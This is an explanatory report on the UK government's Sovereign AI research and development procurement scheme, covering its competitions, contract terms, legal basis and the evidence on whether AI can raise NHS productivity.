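# The UK government's competition for AI start-ups to improve public services

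## What did the UK government launch?

The Sovereign AI Research and Development Procurement Scheme is a UK government programme that pays British start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms to develop and test artificial intelligence (AI) for public bodies. Sovereign AI, a government unit that also invests in British AI companies, runs the scheme through competitions in which a public body sets out a problem and firms bid for contracts to work on it. John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), announced the first four competitions on 31 August 2026 at a meeting of G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in North Carolina. Trade publications covered the announcement on 1 September, including ITPro in *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*.

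The government described the four competitions in its press release, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Firms will work with the Department of Health and Social Care to build AI that automates workflows, coordinates care and supports decisions across the National Health Service (NHS). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade leads a competition to make AI computers more efficient, with the Scaling Inference Lab of ARIA, a state agency that funds high-risk research. The Ministry of Defence wants secure ways to connect its data and systems to the most advanced AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, the state's authority on computer security, is the partner for a competition on the risks of AI agents.

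An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. For example, an agent might read an inbox, write and send the replies, and update the calendar to match, whereas a chatbot might only draft an email for a person to send. "Inference", in the name of the ARIA lab, means running a trained AI model to produce output.

The £100 million in the headline was the most the government then planned to spend over the whole life of the scheme, not just on these four competitions. The government intends the four to test how the scheme works in practice, and expects to add more.

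### How a research contract differs from other public money

Through Sovereign AI, the UK government supports young technology companies by giving them grants, buying shares in them and becoming their customer.

A grant contributes to the cost of a project without making the state a customer for the result. Sovereign AI's own grants for datasets and automated laboratories are typical. They ordinarily cover up to 50% of eligible costs if the recipient will profit from the project, and the rest must come from private sources. The share can reach 70% if the project would not otherwise go ahead and brings wide benefits, and 100% if nobody will exploit the result commercially and access to it is open.

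In an equity investment, the state buys shares in a company. The company can spend the money on any part of its business, such as staff, computers or sales, and the state's return depends on what the company is later worth. The state can invest even if no department has a use for the company's product.

In ordinary purchasing, the product already exists or the supplier knows how to make it. A department specifies what it needs, compares offers and pays for delivery. It has good reason to prefer an established supplier, and may ask bidders for a minimum turnover, cash reserves or a record of similar work. Young companies often have none of these, and the UK government says the scheme removes this barrier.

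Under a research and development contract, the state becomes a customer before the product is finished. It pays a firm to develop and test the product, and the attempt may fail even if the firm does everything it promised. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) describes what the unit is buying as pre-commercial research and development, which covers developing, piloting and validating a technology before wider deployment. The firm keeps the intellectual property it creates.

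The law also treats such purchases differently. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the Procurement Act 2023 allows public bodies to award contracts for developing prototypes without a competition. The Act also does not necessarily require the supplier to hand over the prototype. Sovereign AI has still chosen to hold competitions. At the end of a contract, a department can count on having evidence about whether the technology works, but not on having a service it can roll out.

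### The demonstrator stage

The scheme focuses on what the government calls demonstrator-stage technologies. These are past early research and ready for testing in real operating conditions, but are not yet proven in regular use.

Engineers commonly describe this kind of progress with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 4, the main components work together in a laboratory. At level 7, researchers have shown a prototype in its real setting, and at level 9, the technology has worked successfully in operation. For an AI system that schedules hospital operations, a trial on old patient records would be around the middle of the scale. A prototype that helps a working hospital plan next week's operating lists would be near level 7, and a product that many hospitals rely on every day would be at level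 9. The demonstrator stage lies between the laboratory and routine use. A system can reach level 9 without saving anyone time, because the levels do not measure whether a technology is worth having.

Sovereign AI's case for paying at this stage is that customers want evidence that a product works in real conditions, but a company without customers has nowhere to collect it. A hospital or a military unit can provide both a place to test the product and a first sale. When the government was planning the scheme, it also expected a public contract to make private investors less wary, according to its *Request for Information*, republished by the tender-tracking company Stotles. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the trial being a fair test of what later customers need. A tool shaped around one department's systems may be hard to sell to anyone else.

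### Sovereign AI and its other support

Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 at an event hosted by Wayve, a British self-driving company. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, described it as a cross between a venture capital firm and an arm of the state. James Wise chairs it, and an investment committee decides which companies to back, which Kendall said it does without political interference. In the procurement competitions, by contrast, the departments that set the problems judge the bids with Sovereign AI's staff and independent technical experts.

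The unit's investment fund began with £500 million, according to the business magazine Raconteur (*Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*). In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £60 million for direct investment in companies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Budget confirmed the money on 28 October (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

By the April launch, Sovereign AI had made two equity investments, the first in Callosum, a company that builds AI infrastructure. It had also signed five agreements giving it a right of first refusal when companies next raise money, so it can invest before they make the offer to others. Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor as Chancellor, later put the totals at three equity investments and six companies with computing time (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*).

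That computing time comes from the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded AI supercomputing capacity, which includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn machines. On its web page *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI offered each successful start-up up to 1 million GPU hours. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and 1 million GPU hours is roughly equal to 114 GPUs running nonstop for a year. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (June 2026), Sovereign AI reported more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in three months, and doubled the amount available to the start-ups it supports. Because the computing time is free for recipients, the requests probably exceed what the same companies would have paid for.

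The grants for datasets and laboratories are smaller so far. The first round offered £9 million in awards of £1 million to £9 million, so a single project could have taken all of it. Sovereign AI plans to spend up to £160 million on datasets and laboratories over four years, subject to approval. It also refunds visa costs when companies it supports recruit researchers and engineers from abroad. Winners of procurement contracts can apply for these refunds if they meet the other criteria.

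It is less clear which department is in charge of Sovereign AI. It began under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Prime Minister broke up on 22 July 2026. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, took over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on support for innovative firms. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which set out these moves, does not mention Sovereign AI, but Raconteur reported that the two departments share governance of the fund.

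Later evidence fits that account but does not settle the details. In September the government told a parliamentary committee that the Cabinet Office leads on overall AI strategy, while the business department keeps some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure. It added that a few of the old department's functions had not yet been permanently reassigned, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The business department leads the competition on computing, and the Cabinet Office announced the first contracts.

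### Timeline and total budget

The scheme went from a first consultation with companies to its first contracts in about eight months:

- April 2026: the government issues a request for information, asking companies how it should design the scheme. Replies are due by 16 May.
- 31 August 2026: Healey announces the first four competitions, with up to £100 million for the scheme as a whole.
- 7 September 2026: Sovereign AI schedules a briefing for suppliers, and every place goes in advance.
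- 2 December 2026: the government names the first two winners, Arondite in the defence competition and Doubleword in the one on computing.
- 7 December 2026: a second round is due to open, according to Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*.

The planned total rose from £80 million, the value Stotles listed for the request for information, to £100 million at launch. It had reached £180 million when the government announced the winners in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

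The second increase came between early September and 2 December. Sovereign AI was still advertising up to £100 million on its website when it announced the supplier briefing. A later version of the page gives the figure as up to £180 million, with the wording about the scheme otherwise almost identical. The government does not appear to have explained the change. The October Budget does not seem to account for it, because the £60 million added to the Sovereign AI Fund was for investing directly in companies, and the procurement scheme grew by £80 million.

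Both totals are maximums, so the government has not committed to spending either amount. The first two contracts, worth £3.1 million and £2 million, together make up less than 3% of the £180 million.

### The government's aims

The first reason ministers gave for the scheme in the August announcement was better public services: shorter NHS waiting lists, better patient care, and stronger cyber and national security, with benefits for people "in every postcode". Healey also wanted the UK to secure more of the jobs and growth that AI brings.

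The government also wants promising companies to stay in the UK and "start here, scale here and win globally", and it sees a first public contract as a way to help them do so. ITPro linked this aim to a 2025 report by Founders Forum Group, a network for entrepreneurs, in which one in three AI start-ups said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. This is more a sign of discontent than a forecast, since a company can consider moving for years without doing so. The same start-ups complained about access to capital and talent, and a procurement contract helps only indirectly with either.

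The word "sovereign" suggests a third aim. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using and controlling the AI it relies on without another country's permission. At the April launch, Kendall said that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", and argued that this would give it greater control over the technology. In HM Treasury's October announcement, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the country must not depend entirely on technology built overseas.

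A single contract can serve all of these aims, but they can also conflict. A British firm might use an NHS trial to perfect a product that it then sells mainly in the United States, which would serve industrial policy but do little for NHS patients. A hospital might get the best results from a large foreign supplier, but the scheme is open only to start-ups and smaller firms registered in the UK. Ministers have not said which aim takes priority.

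Only the NHS competition concerns a service that most citizens use directly, although the government presented the launch as a way to fix public services. The computing competition is for the researchers and businesses that use public supercomputers, and the defence one is for the armed forces. Sovereign AI wrote the AI agents brief for chief information security officers, the managers responsible for an organisation's computer security. Patients and taxpayers may eventually benefit indirectly from all of this, through cheaper computing or fewer cyberattacks. The first two contracts were for defence and computing.

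## How does a company win a contract, and on what terms?

A company first joins a list of approved suppliers and then submits a full proposal to one of the competitions. Officials and outside experts judge the proposals, and the winners sign contracts worth between £250,000 and £10 million. The official competition guidance contains the detailed rules. *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026) summarised the guidance on the day of the launch.

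### Who can apply

The scheme is open to start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms that are registered in the UK and develop AI there. Sovereign AI sets no minimum for turnover, net assets or cash reserves, and Salvador adds that a firm needs no trading history. A new company could apply if its technology were mature enough.

Registration is a weak test of nationality, because a company registered in the UK can have foreign owners. Under the published wording, a small British subsidiary of an American company might qualify. The requirement to develop AI in the UK does more to keep the work in the country. The Cabinet Office says Doubleword and Arondite will do all their project development in the UK.

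The Procurement Act 2023 defines a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to £44 million or a balance sheet of up to £38 million. If the scheme uses the same definition, it can include fairly substantial companies. Arondite has 80 employees and expects to have about 150 by summer 2027. It had also recently won a Royal Navy contract worth several million pounds, so public buyers had not shut it out. The first awards therefore provide little evidence of whether the relaxed entry rules bring in newcomers.

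### From supplier list to award

The approved supplier list lets officials check that a firm is eligible before the firm writes a full proposal. Firms on the list still have to compete for work.

Each full proposal responds to a problem set by a department. The UK government says that Sovereign AI's staff, the department and independent technical experts then assess the proposal against criteria in the guidance. The three groups presumably bring different knowledge. For example, a hospital manager can judge whether a scheduling tool would fit into a working day, and an engineer can judge whether the firm is likely to get it working.

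The descriptions of the four problems on Sovereign AI's website give bidders some idea of what the assessors want. According to these descriptions, solutions to the NHS problem should bring measurable efficiency gains across the whole system, and solutions to the AI agents problem should preferably support wide adoption, for example by building on open-source frameworks. The descriptions don't include the relative weights of price and technical quality. This weighting matters more than usual in a research competition, because nobody can fully specify the finished product and the cheapest bidder may be offering the least.

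Sovereign AI uses four criteria to decide which start-ups get free computing time: strategic relevance to the UK, a route to growth, technical quality and research ambition, and a real need for computing power. These criteria indicate what the unit's staff look for in a company, though they do not govern the procurement competitions.

The government named the first winners 13 weeks after opening the competitions, whereas a standard public competition often takes 24 weeks or more from the first notice to the award.

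### Application deadlines

The guidance set bid deadlines of 1 October 2026, 1 December 2026 and 1 February 2027, according to Salvador. The government announced the first two contracts on 2 December, a day after the second deadline, so they almost certainly came from bids submitted by 1 October. If later rounds take as long, firms that applied by 1 December can expect decisions around early February, and those that apply by 1 February in early April.

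Wraight reported that the next round opens on Monday 7 December, which is not one of the three dates. The simplest explanation is that each round closes before the next one opens. The second would then have closed on 1 December, and the third would run for eight weeks from 7 December to 1 February. However, Wraight calls the December round the second, so the government may instead have changed the timetable after it increased the budget. A firm should check the current guidance before relying on the February date.

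The first deadline favoured companies that were already prepared. Applicants had a month to join the supplier list and write a proposal, and Sovereign AI held its supplier briefing a week into that month. A firm already in contact with a department would have found the deadline much easier to meet than one that had never sold to government.

### What a contract can pay for

Sovereign AI expects most contracts to be worth between £1 million and £3 million. Doubleword's £2 million contract is in the middle of this range, and Arondite's £3.1 million contract is just above it. With the full £180 million, the government could award between 60 and 180 contracts of the expected size, or 18 contracts at the £10 million maximum.

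Projects must fall between technology readiness levels 4 and 8, which is a wide range. A firm at level 4 still has a lot to invent, while a firm at level 8 has a complete system that has passed its tests and mainly has to install it and show that it works reliably in use.

Salvador reported that at least half of a contract's value must go directly on research and development services. Without this rule, a firm with a nearly finished product could present an ordinary sale as research. The rest can go on other things, which might include equipment or connecting a tool to a department's computers. Testing AI in a hospital or on a military network often involves a lot of this connection work, so requiring a much higher research share could make realistic trials harder.

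### Intellectual property

The firm owns the intellectual property it creates, and the government gets a licence to use the outputs, data and results for public-sector purposes. Contracts of this kind usually distinguish background intellectual property, which the firm already had, from foreground intellectual property, which it creates during the project.

In the April 2026 request for information, the government proposed that firms own both kinds and that it keep the right to use the foreground. It said it needed this right to comply with procurement law and retain knowledge, and that it did not intend to capture any economic value, according to the copy published by Stotles.

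If a firm developed a surgery-scheduling tool under an NHS contract, it could sell the tool to private hospitals or health services abroad without giving the state a share of the income. The NHS could keep using what the project produced and learn from the trial results. The phrase "public-sector purposes" also sounds broad enough to cover other public bodies, although a licence can restrict who uses software and how.

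It is less certain that the government could hire another company to maintain or improve the tool. It would probably need the source code and permission to use any background technology the tool depends on. Arondite's project, for example, adds two AI capabilities to Cobalt, a platform that parts of the armed forces already use. If the final licence covers only the foreground, as the April proposal did, the Ministry of Defence could have rights to the additions but still need Arondite's permission to run Cobalt.

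The former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) shared more of the results in its programme to develop AI tutors for schools, the *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, while Sovereign AI has put more emphasis on giving each winner something to sell. Suppliers in the DSIT programme own the intellectual property in their prototypes, but the government owns the quality standard they help to design. The government shares the standard and other findings with the rest of the market so that competitors need not pay for the same research again.

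### Upfront payment

A supplier that is paid only after doing the work must cover salaries and computers until then. The scheme may therefore pay a firm in advance if the firm shows it would otherwise have cash-flow problems. Advance payment is discretionary, so a firm cannot count on it when deciding whether to bid.

In this invented example, a start-up with £300,000 in the bank wins an 18-month contract worth £2 million, the same length and value as Doubleword's. It must spend at least £1 million on research and development services. For simplicity, the project costs exactly £2 million, spread evenly at about £111,000 a month, and the firm has no other income or spending.

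If the government pays in six equal instalments, one month after each quarter ends, the first £333,000 arrives at the end of month 4. By then the firm's costs have reached £444,000, and it has been out of money since month 3.

Now suppose the government pays £500,000 at the start and the other £1.5 million in six instalments of £250,000 on the same dates. The table shows the firm's bank balance just before each instalment arrives and after the last one.

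| Point in the project | Paid only in arrears | With £500,000 upfront |
|---|---|---|
| End of month 4 | −£144,000 | £356,000 |
| End of month 7 | −£144,000 | £272,000 |
| End of month 10 | −£144,000 | £189,000 |
| End of month 13 | −£144,000 | £106,000 |
| End of month 16 | −£144,000 | £22,000 |
| End of month 19, before the last instalment | −£33,000 | £50,000 |
| After the last instalment | £300,000 | £300,000 |

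The firm receives £2 million and ends with the same balance with or without the advance. Without it, the firm would need to borrow £144,000 or raise it from investors to complete the contract. Removing the minimum cash reserve lets such a firm bid, but it may still lack the cash to carry out the work if it wins. On this schedule, an advance of £400,000 would leave the firm about £11,000 short at the end of month 16.

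The advance moves risk from the company to the taxpayer. If the company collapsed after two months, it would have done £222,000 of work and received £500,000, and the government might struggle to recover the difference. Smaller advances tied to stages of the project would reduce that risk but require more paperwork.

### How the terms changed after April

The final terms allow larger contracts than the April request for information proposed, and give companies less freedom to choose the problem.

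| Term | April 2026 proposal | Terms after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | £80 million | Up to £100 million, later £180 million |
| Contract value | Up to £5 million | £250,000 to £10 million |
| Length | 12 to 24 months | 18 months for Doubleword |
| Subject | Five Sovereign AI focus areas, with further challenges from departments | Challenges set with public bodies |
| Expected result | A demonstrator, not a final commercial product | Technology at readiness levels 4 to 8 |
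| Intellectual property | Firm owns it; government can use the foreground | Firm owns what it creates; government has a licence for public-sector purposes |

Under the April proposal, a company could have applied with a project that fitted one of Sovereign AI's focus areas, even if no department had asked for it. The launched scheme starts from problems that public bodies have chosen, so somebody in government should be more likely to want the result, but a promising company may have to wait for a suitable competition. The April document also mentioned scientific discovery, transport and energy, but none of these has its own competition among the first four.

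Doubling the maximum to £10 million lets the government fund expensive projects, such as those that need new hardware. It also lets it concentrate the money on fewer companies.

### The legal basis

The Procurement Act 2023 normally requires public bodies to follow set procedures for contracts above a threshold, which is about £135,000 for most central government purchases of goods and services. Every contract in the scheme exceeds this, but the Act exempts some types of contract, including certain ones for research and development services.

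DSIT used this exemption, in paragraph 22 of Schedule 2, for its tutoring programme. It explained that the results were for the benefit of the public and that the contracts did not cover supplying the tutoring tools, which the government would buy separately. Sovereign AI's scheme looks similar because it also pays for research and leaves any wider purchase for later.

The research exemption is therefore the most likely legal basis, although neither the launch announcement nor Sovereign AI's page about the scheme names one. Most of the Act does not apply to an exempt contract, but a contract awarded under the separate rule on prototypes that Sanchez-Graells described remains subject to the Act.

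Officials have more freedom when a contract is exempt, but bidders are less protected. DSIT still held a competition for its tutoring contracts, with a participant selection stage and two assessment stages, but it warned that its notices would not contain all the information that procurement regulations usually require. A company that lost an exempt competition could not rely on the Act's usual remedies. It would probably have to argue that the exemption did not apply, or ask a court to review whether the government had acted lawfully.

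The exemption fits some projects better than others. Testing whether a new scheduling method works is clearly research, but Doubleword's contract also gives the government access to working AI models for 18 months, which sounds partly like an ordinary computing service. The government can argue that it needs this access to test the technology, and the minimum research share strengthens that argument.

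The Act also has a national security exemption, which might cover the defence contract. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office and HM Treasury issued guidance that prioritises national security in purchases involving AI and several other industries (Civil Service World, *Departments get new procurement guidance prioritising national security*, 2026). The following month UKRI (2026), the UK's main public research funder, cited recent government guidance on national security when it declared a £275 million supercomputer contract exempt under paragraph 25 of Schedule 2. It stopped the procurement process it had been planning under the Act.

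### Trade and subsidy rules

Governments that sign procurement treaties usually promise not to exclude each other's companies. The UK belongs to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, under which each member lists the services it will open to foreign bidders. The UK's list includes computer services but not research and development services.

The government can more easily defend restricting a competition to UK companies if it is buying research. If a contract mainly paid for an established computing service, a foreign company would have a stronger argument that it should have been able to bid. This applies even to contracts exempt from the Procurement Act, because an exemption does not by itself cancel the UK's international commitments.

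Under subsidy law, an advantage that a company could not get on normal market terms can count as a subsidy. Grants commonly give such an advantage, and an earlier grant competition, Innovate UK's *Sovereign AI*, used an existing subsidy scheme for research and innovation. Buying research at a fair market price gives the supplier no such advantage, because the government gets something of equal value in return.

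If the government overpaid a company, the excess would be a subsidy. Competition between bidders helps to show that the price is fair, and the government also gets a licence, which has value beyond the trial. Competition is weaker evidence of a fair price if only one or two firms bid. Restricting the competition to small British firms makes so few bids more likely, especially for specialised defence or computing projects.

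### When the investor is also the customer

Sovereign AI can own shares in a company and also help decide whether that company wins a public contract. Its staff have a reason to want the companies they have invested in to succeed, and a contract that attracts other investors could raise the value of the state's shares.

Suppose Sovereign AI owns 5% of a start-up, and winning a contract leads investors to value the company at £20 million more. The state's stake gains £1 million on paper, whether or not the technology helps the department. A competing bidder might reasonably wonder whether Sovereign AI could judge both proposals fairly.

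Bidding also carries a confidentiality risk. A bid may reveal a company's prices, technical plans and financial weaknesses. Sovereign AI has a right of first refusal on investing in some companies, and it could use information from a procurement competition to decide whether to exercise that right.

Combining the roles of investor and customer has practical advantages. Staff who have examined a company's technology may be better at judging whether it can deliver, and a start-up may need both investment and a customer. Sovereign AI encourages companies to use several kinds of support and lets them apply for computing time and other programmes in one application. Doubleword had improved the efficiency of AI on Isambard-AI before it won its contract. Access to computing time can help a company produce the evidence it needs to win a competition, and a rival without access may find that evidence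 harder to get.

Departments and independent experts assess bids alongside Sovereign AI's staff, which provides some protection against conflicts of interest. But the UK government did not explain in its launch announcement who appoints the experts, or whether the other assessors can overrule Sovereign AI. On its website, the unit describes checks on companies that receive investment or computing time, but not how it handles conflicts of interest in procurement.

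The Procurement Act requires public bodies to identify and manage conflicts of interest, but this duty does not automatically apply to exempt contracts. If Sovereign AI is using the research exemption, it needs equivalent rules. It could keep staff who manage its investment in a company away from bids by that company and its competitors, and restrict investors' access to confidential proposals. It could also disclose any shares or investment rights it holds in a winner when it announces the contract.

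## What does the NHS competition ask for, and can AI deliver it?

The NHS competition is for AI that automates workflows, coordinates care or supports decisions. Sovereign AI wants measurable efficiency gains across the whole system, as well as lower costs, more free capacity and a better working life for staff.

This lets bidders choose which problem to solve. One firm could propose software that drafts discharge letters, and another could propose a tool that matches operating theatre slots to patients, surgeons and beds. In describing the competition, neither Sovereign AI nor the UK government set a savings target or named the hospitals where firms would test their products.

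No firm has yet won an NHS contract, since both winners the Cabinet Office named in December were in other competitions. A firm could still win one in a later round. Until then, the NHS's experience with earlier AI tools is the best guide to what a winner could achieve.

### The productivity target

Sovereign AI wants projects to support the UK government's 10 Year Health Plan, which covers England only. In the plan's executive summary, *Fit for the future* (2025), the government aims to make the NHS "the most AI-enabled care system in the world". It promises wider use of AI note-taking and a single login for staff, and says every hospital will be "fully AI-enabled" within the plan's ten years.

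The full plan sets a more precise target of 2% annual growth in NHS productivity for three years. The UK government says this will return productivity at least to its pre-pandemic level by the end of the Parliament. Measured productivity fell by 20% to 25% during the pandemic. Three years of 2% growth is only about 6% in total, which would be enough only if the NHS had already made up most of the loss.

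According to the plan, NHS spending will total well over £2 trillion across ten years, or more than £200 billion a year on average. A 2% gain is therefore worth over £4 billion a year, more than 20 times the maximum budget of the whole procurement scheme.

The government also wrote that technology can free up as much as 60% of an individual NHS staff member's work. This figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of tasks that technology might take over. It is hard to reconcile with NHS productivity growth, which has historically been about 0.6% a year.

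That historical figure comes from *Productivity plan* (O'Mahony, 2026), a paper by the finance chief of NHS England, which oversees health services in England. O'Mahony reported that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2024/25, and by 2.6% in acute hospitals in the first half of 2025/26. The NHS was therefore beating its target before the competition opened.

Most of the 2025/26 gains came from tighter management. Between April and November 2025, hospitals spent 42% less on agency staff than a year earlier, and hospital stays for planned care were 2% shorter. O'Mahony expects technology to matter more in later years, because a hospital can only catch up with the best performers once.

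### How the NHS measures productivity

Productivity is the amount of care the NHS delivers for the resources it uses. NHS England estimates how much it has grown at each trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services, by comparing growth in output with growth in input:

productivity growth = (1 + output growth) ÷ (1 + input growth) − 1

If a trust delivers 10% more care using 5% more resources, its productivity grows by 1.10 ÷ 1.05 − 1, or 4.8%.

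Output is a count of activity, such as appointments, operations, scans and ambulance call-outs. NHS England weights each type by its average cost, so a complex operation counts for more than a routine appointment. It also adjusts for the number of working days, because a hospital can fit more planned operations into March than February while paying about the same in salaries. Input is spending adjusted for inflation.

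The measure mostly leaves out the quality of care. A hip replacement counts the same however much it improves the patient's life. If AI helped surgeons get better results from the same number of operations, patients would benefit but measured productivity would not change.

Official estimates can also differ. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that healthcare productivity fell 1.5% in the second quarter of 2025, while NHS England's figures showed growth, according to Healthcare Management's *'We're turning a corner', Streeting hails NHS productivity growth*. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, preferred NHS England's measure because it covered only acute care, where the data are better established. Both bodies have since worked on their methods, but the ONS still advises against comparing their estimates directly.

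National figures like these are too coarse to show the effect of one contract. To demonstrate a gain, a firm would need to compare wards or clinics that use its system with similar ones that do not.

### Why saved minutes may not mean more patients

When AI saves a doctor time, output rises only if the hospital uses that time to treat someone else. In this invented example, a clinic sees 12 patients in a four-hour session, at 20 minutes each. AI note-taking saves three minutes per patient, or 36 minutes in all, and raises the session's cost by 1%. The example assumes that every patient counts equally towards output and that an extra patient adds no other costs.

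| Use of the 36 minutes | Patients seen | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor finishes on time instead of staying late unpaid | 12 | −1.0% |
| The clinic books one more patient | 13 | +7.3% |
| The clinic books two more patients | 14 | +15.5% |

The same software at the same price produces either a small loss or a large gain. When it produces a loss, it doesn't shorten the waiting list, but it still has value, because a doctor who gets home on time may be less likely to quit, and improving staff experience is one of the competition's aims.

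The time saved is only three minutes per appointment, so to book more patients the clinic has to shorten its appointments in advance and trust that the software will work. It may also need more nursing time or more scans. If the extra patients need surgery, the queue may move from the clinic to the operating theatre.

Some useful AI could make productivity appear to fall. Suppose an automated phone call replaces one of the 12 appointments and the clinic leaves the slot empty. If the trust does not record the call as an appointment, measured productivity drops by 9.2%, although all 12 patients received care. O'Mahony acknowledged that technology which removes the need for an appointment can make measured activity look flat or declining.

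### What the evidence shows

Ministers mention AI note-taking, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, more than any other use. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

In July 2026 Preet Kaur Gill, a health minister, told the inquiry behind the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) that trials at Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust suggested a saving of about five minutes per patient. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, put the saving at two to three minutes in a 10-minute consultation for planned care, and at 30% to 50% of a clinician's time in emergency departments.

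These figures are promising but weak as evidence. Neither witness said how many clinicians took part, how the trials recorded time or whether there was a comparison group. Thompson also drew on conversations with clinicians during hospital visits. Clinicians' estimates can easily leave out time spent correcting a draft, whereas a computer log of when they opened and closed the note would include it. A fair test would also check whether the work had moved to the evening or to a colleague.

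Thompson considered the time saved less important than the full attention doctors can give patients now that they no longer have to listen, diagnose and type at once. NHS England's productivity measure would not capture that attention either.

The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, provides much stronger evidence on one use of AI in chest imaging, although the result was disappointing. It tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The researchers switched this prioritisation on or off at random each day and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff.

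| Outcome | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 45,987 | 47,339 |
| Median time to a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

A CT scan gives doctors a more detailed picture than an X-ray. The small differences between the groups could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the time to a CT scan ran from a 7% reduction to a 2% increase, so a large benefit is unlikely.

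The most likely explanation is that patients were held up by the wait for a CT appointment and a specialist, rather than by the reading of the X-ray. A patient whose X-ray is read first still has to wait for both. Even among patients who had a CT scan within 14 days, the median wait was eight days in both groups.

The AI analysed chest X-rays in both groups, so the trial could not show whether it helped radiologists spot cancers they would otherwise have missed. Gill told the Lords committee that clinicians had described such cases. She said half of trusts already had the technology and that the government wanted it in all of them by the end of the Parliament.

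Bidders in the NHS competition should find the slowest step in a patient's care before choosing what to automate, because a tool that speeds up any other step may work perfectly and still save patients no time.

### What slowed earlier programmes

AI can also take a long time to reach patients. In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest imaging at 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, working through 12 regional networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from University College London, followed 10 of the networks. It drew on 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

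NHS England expected contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use in December. The three networks the researchers studied in most depth missed both dates.

| Network | Contract signed | Start of clinical use across its trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| B | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| C | September 2024 | January 2025 |

By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, the tools were running in 43 of the 66 trusts. A similar delay could use up much of a Sovereign AI contract such as Doubleword's, which lasts only 18 months.

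**Contracting.** Each network received four to nine bids. Some of the staff judging them doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart, and some found the paperwork too long and technical. Losing suppliers questioned the decisions, in some cases alleging bias or bringing legal challenges. The networks had no power to sign contracts for their member trusts, so some chose a lead trust while others left each trust to sign its own.

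Sovereign AI's scheme could avoid much of this during a trial, because the government runs the competition centrally. The problem could return if dozens of trusts later wanted to buy the finished product.

The chest-imaging tools had to work with the old software each trust used to manage radiology and store images. Ramsay and colleagues found that bidders had done little to adapt their plans to these systems, even when the specifications described them. Seeing a product run on the trust's own computers might have helped staff choose.

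Outdated IT can also cancel out the benefits of a new tool. The King's Fund, another health think tank, argued that AI note-taking can transform productivity only if staff do not spend 30 minutes every morning logging in to outdated systems. In the clinic example above, those 30 minutes would use up most of the 36 that the AI saved.

The programme was meant to ease pressure on radiology departments, but it needed their overworked clinicians to assess products, attend training and agree on new ways of working, often during the busy winter months. Trusts also told staff to read each image themselves before looking at the AI's results. This was a sensible precaution with a new tool, but it limited how much reading time the AI could save.

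**Clinical safety approval.** Before using the tools, trusts assessed the risks to patients and followed their own approval processes. These processes varied, so approval at one hospital did not guarantee approval at another.

The national rules are changing too. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, while a tool that only plans staff rotas normally does not. In September 2026 the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published an expert commission's recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The government accepted all 44, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Clearer rules should eventually help firms, but a company that starts a project now may have to adapt to them halfway through.

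Trusts had to complete data protection assessments, and the data they needed to judge the tools' impact varied in quality and availability. The competition demands measurable gains, but a hospital that has not recorded how long a task takes before it adopts AI cannot show later that AI made the task faster. New software can also disrupt the records. NHS England lists introducing new patient record systems among the known causes of errors in its productivity data.

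The chest-imaging programme has not yet shown whether the tools were worth adopting. Ramsay and colleagues studied how trusts bought and prepared for them, and left the effects on patients and costs to a second evaluation. That evaluation's protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, described the evidence on real-world use and cost-effectiveness as limited.

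### The case for optimism

None of these obstacles is unique to AI, and some places dealt with them better than others. Ramsay and colleagues found that progress was easier with dedicated project managers, clinicians who championed the tools, and networks that shared expertise. A firm can plan for this because up to half of a Sovereign AI contract can pay for things other than research and development services.

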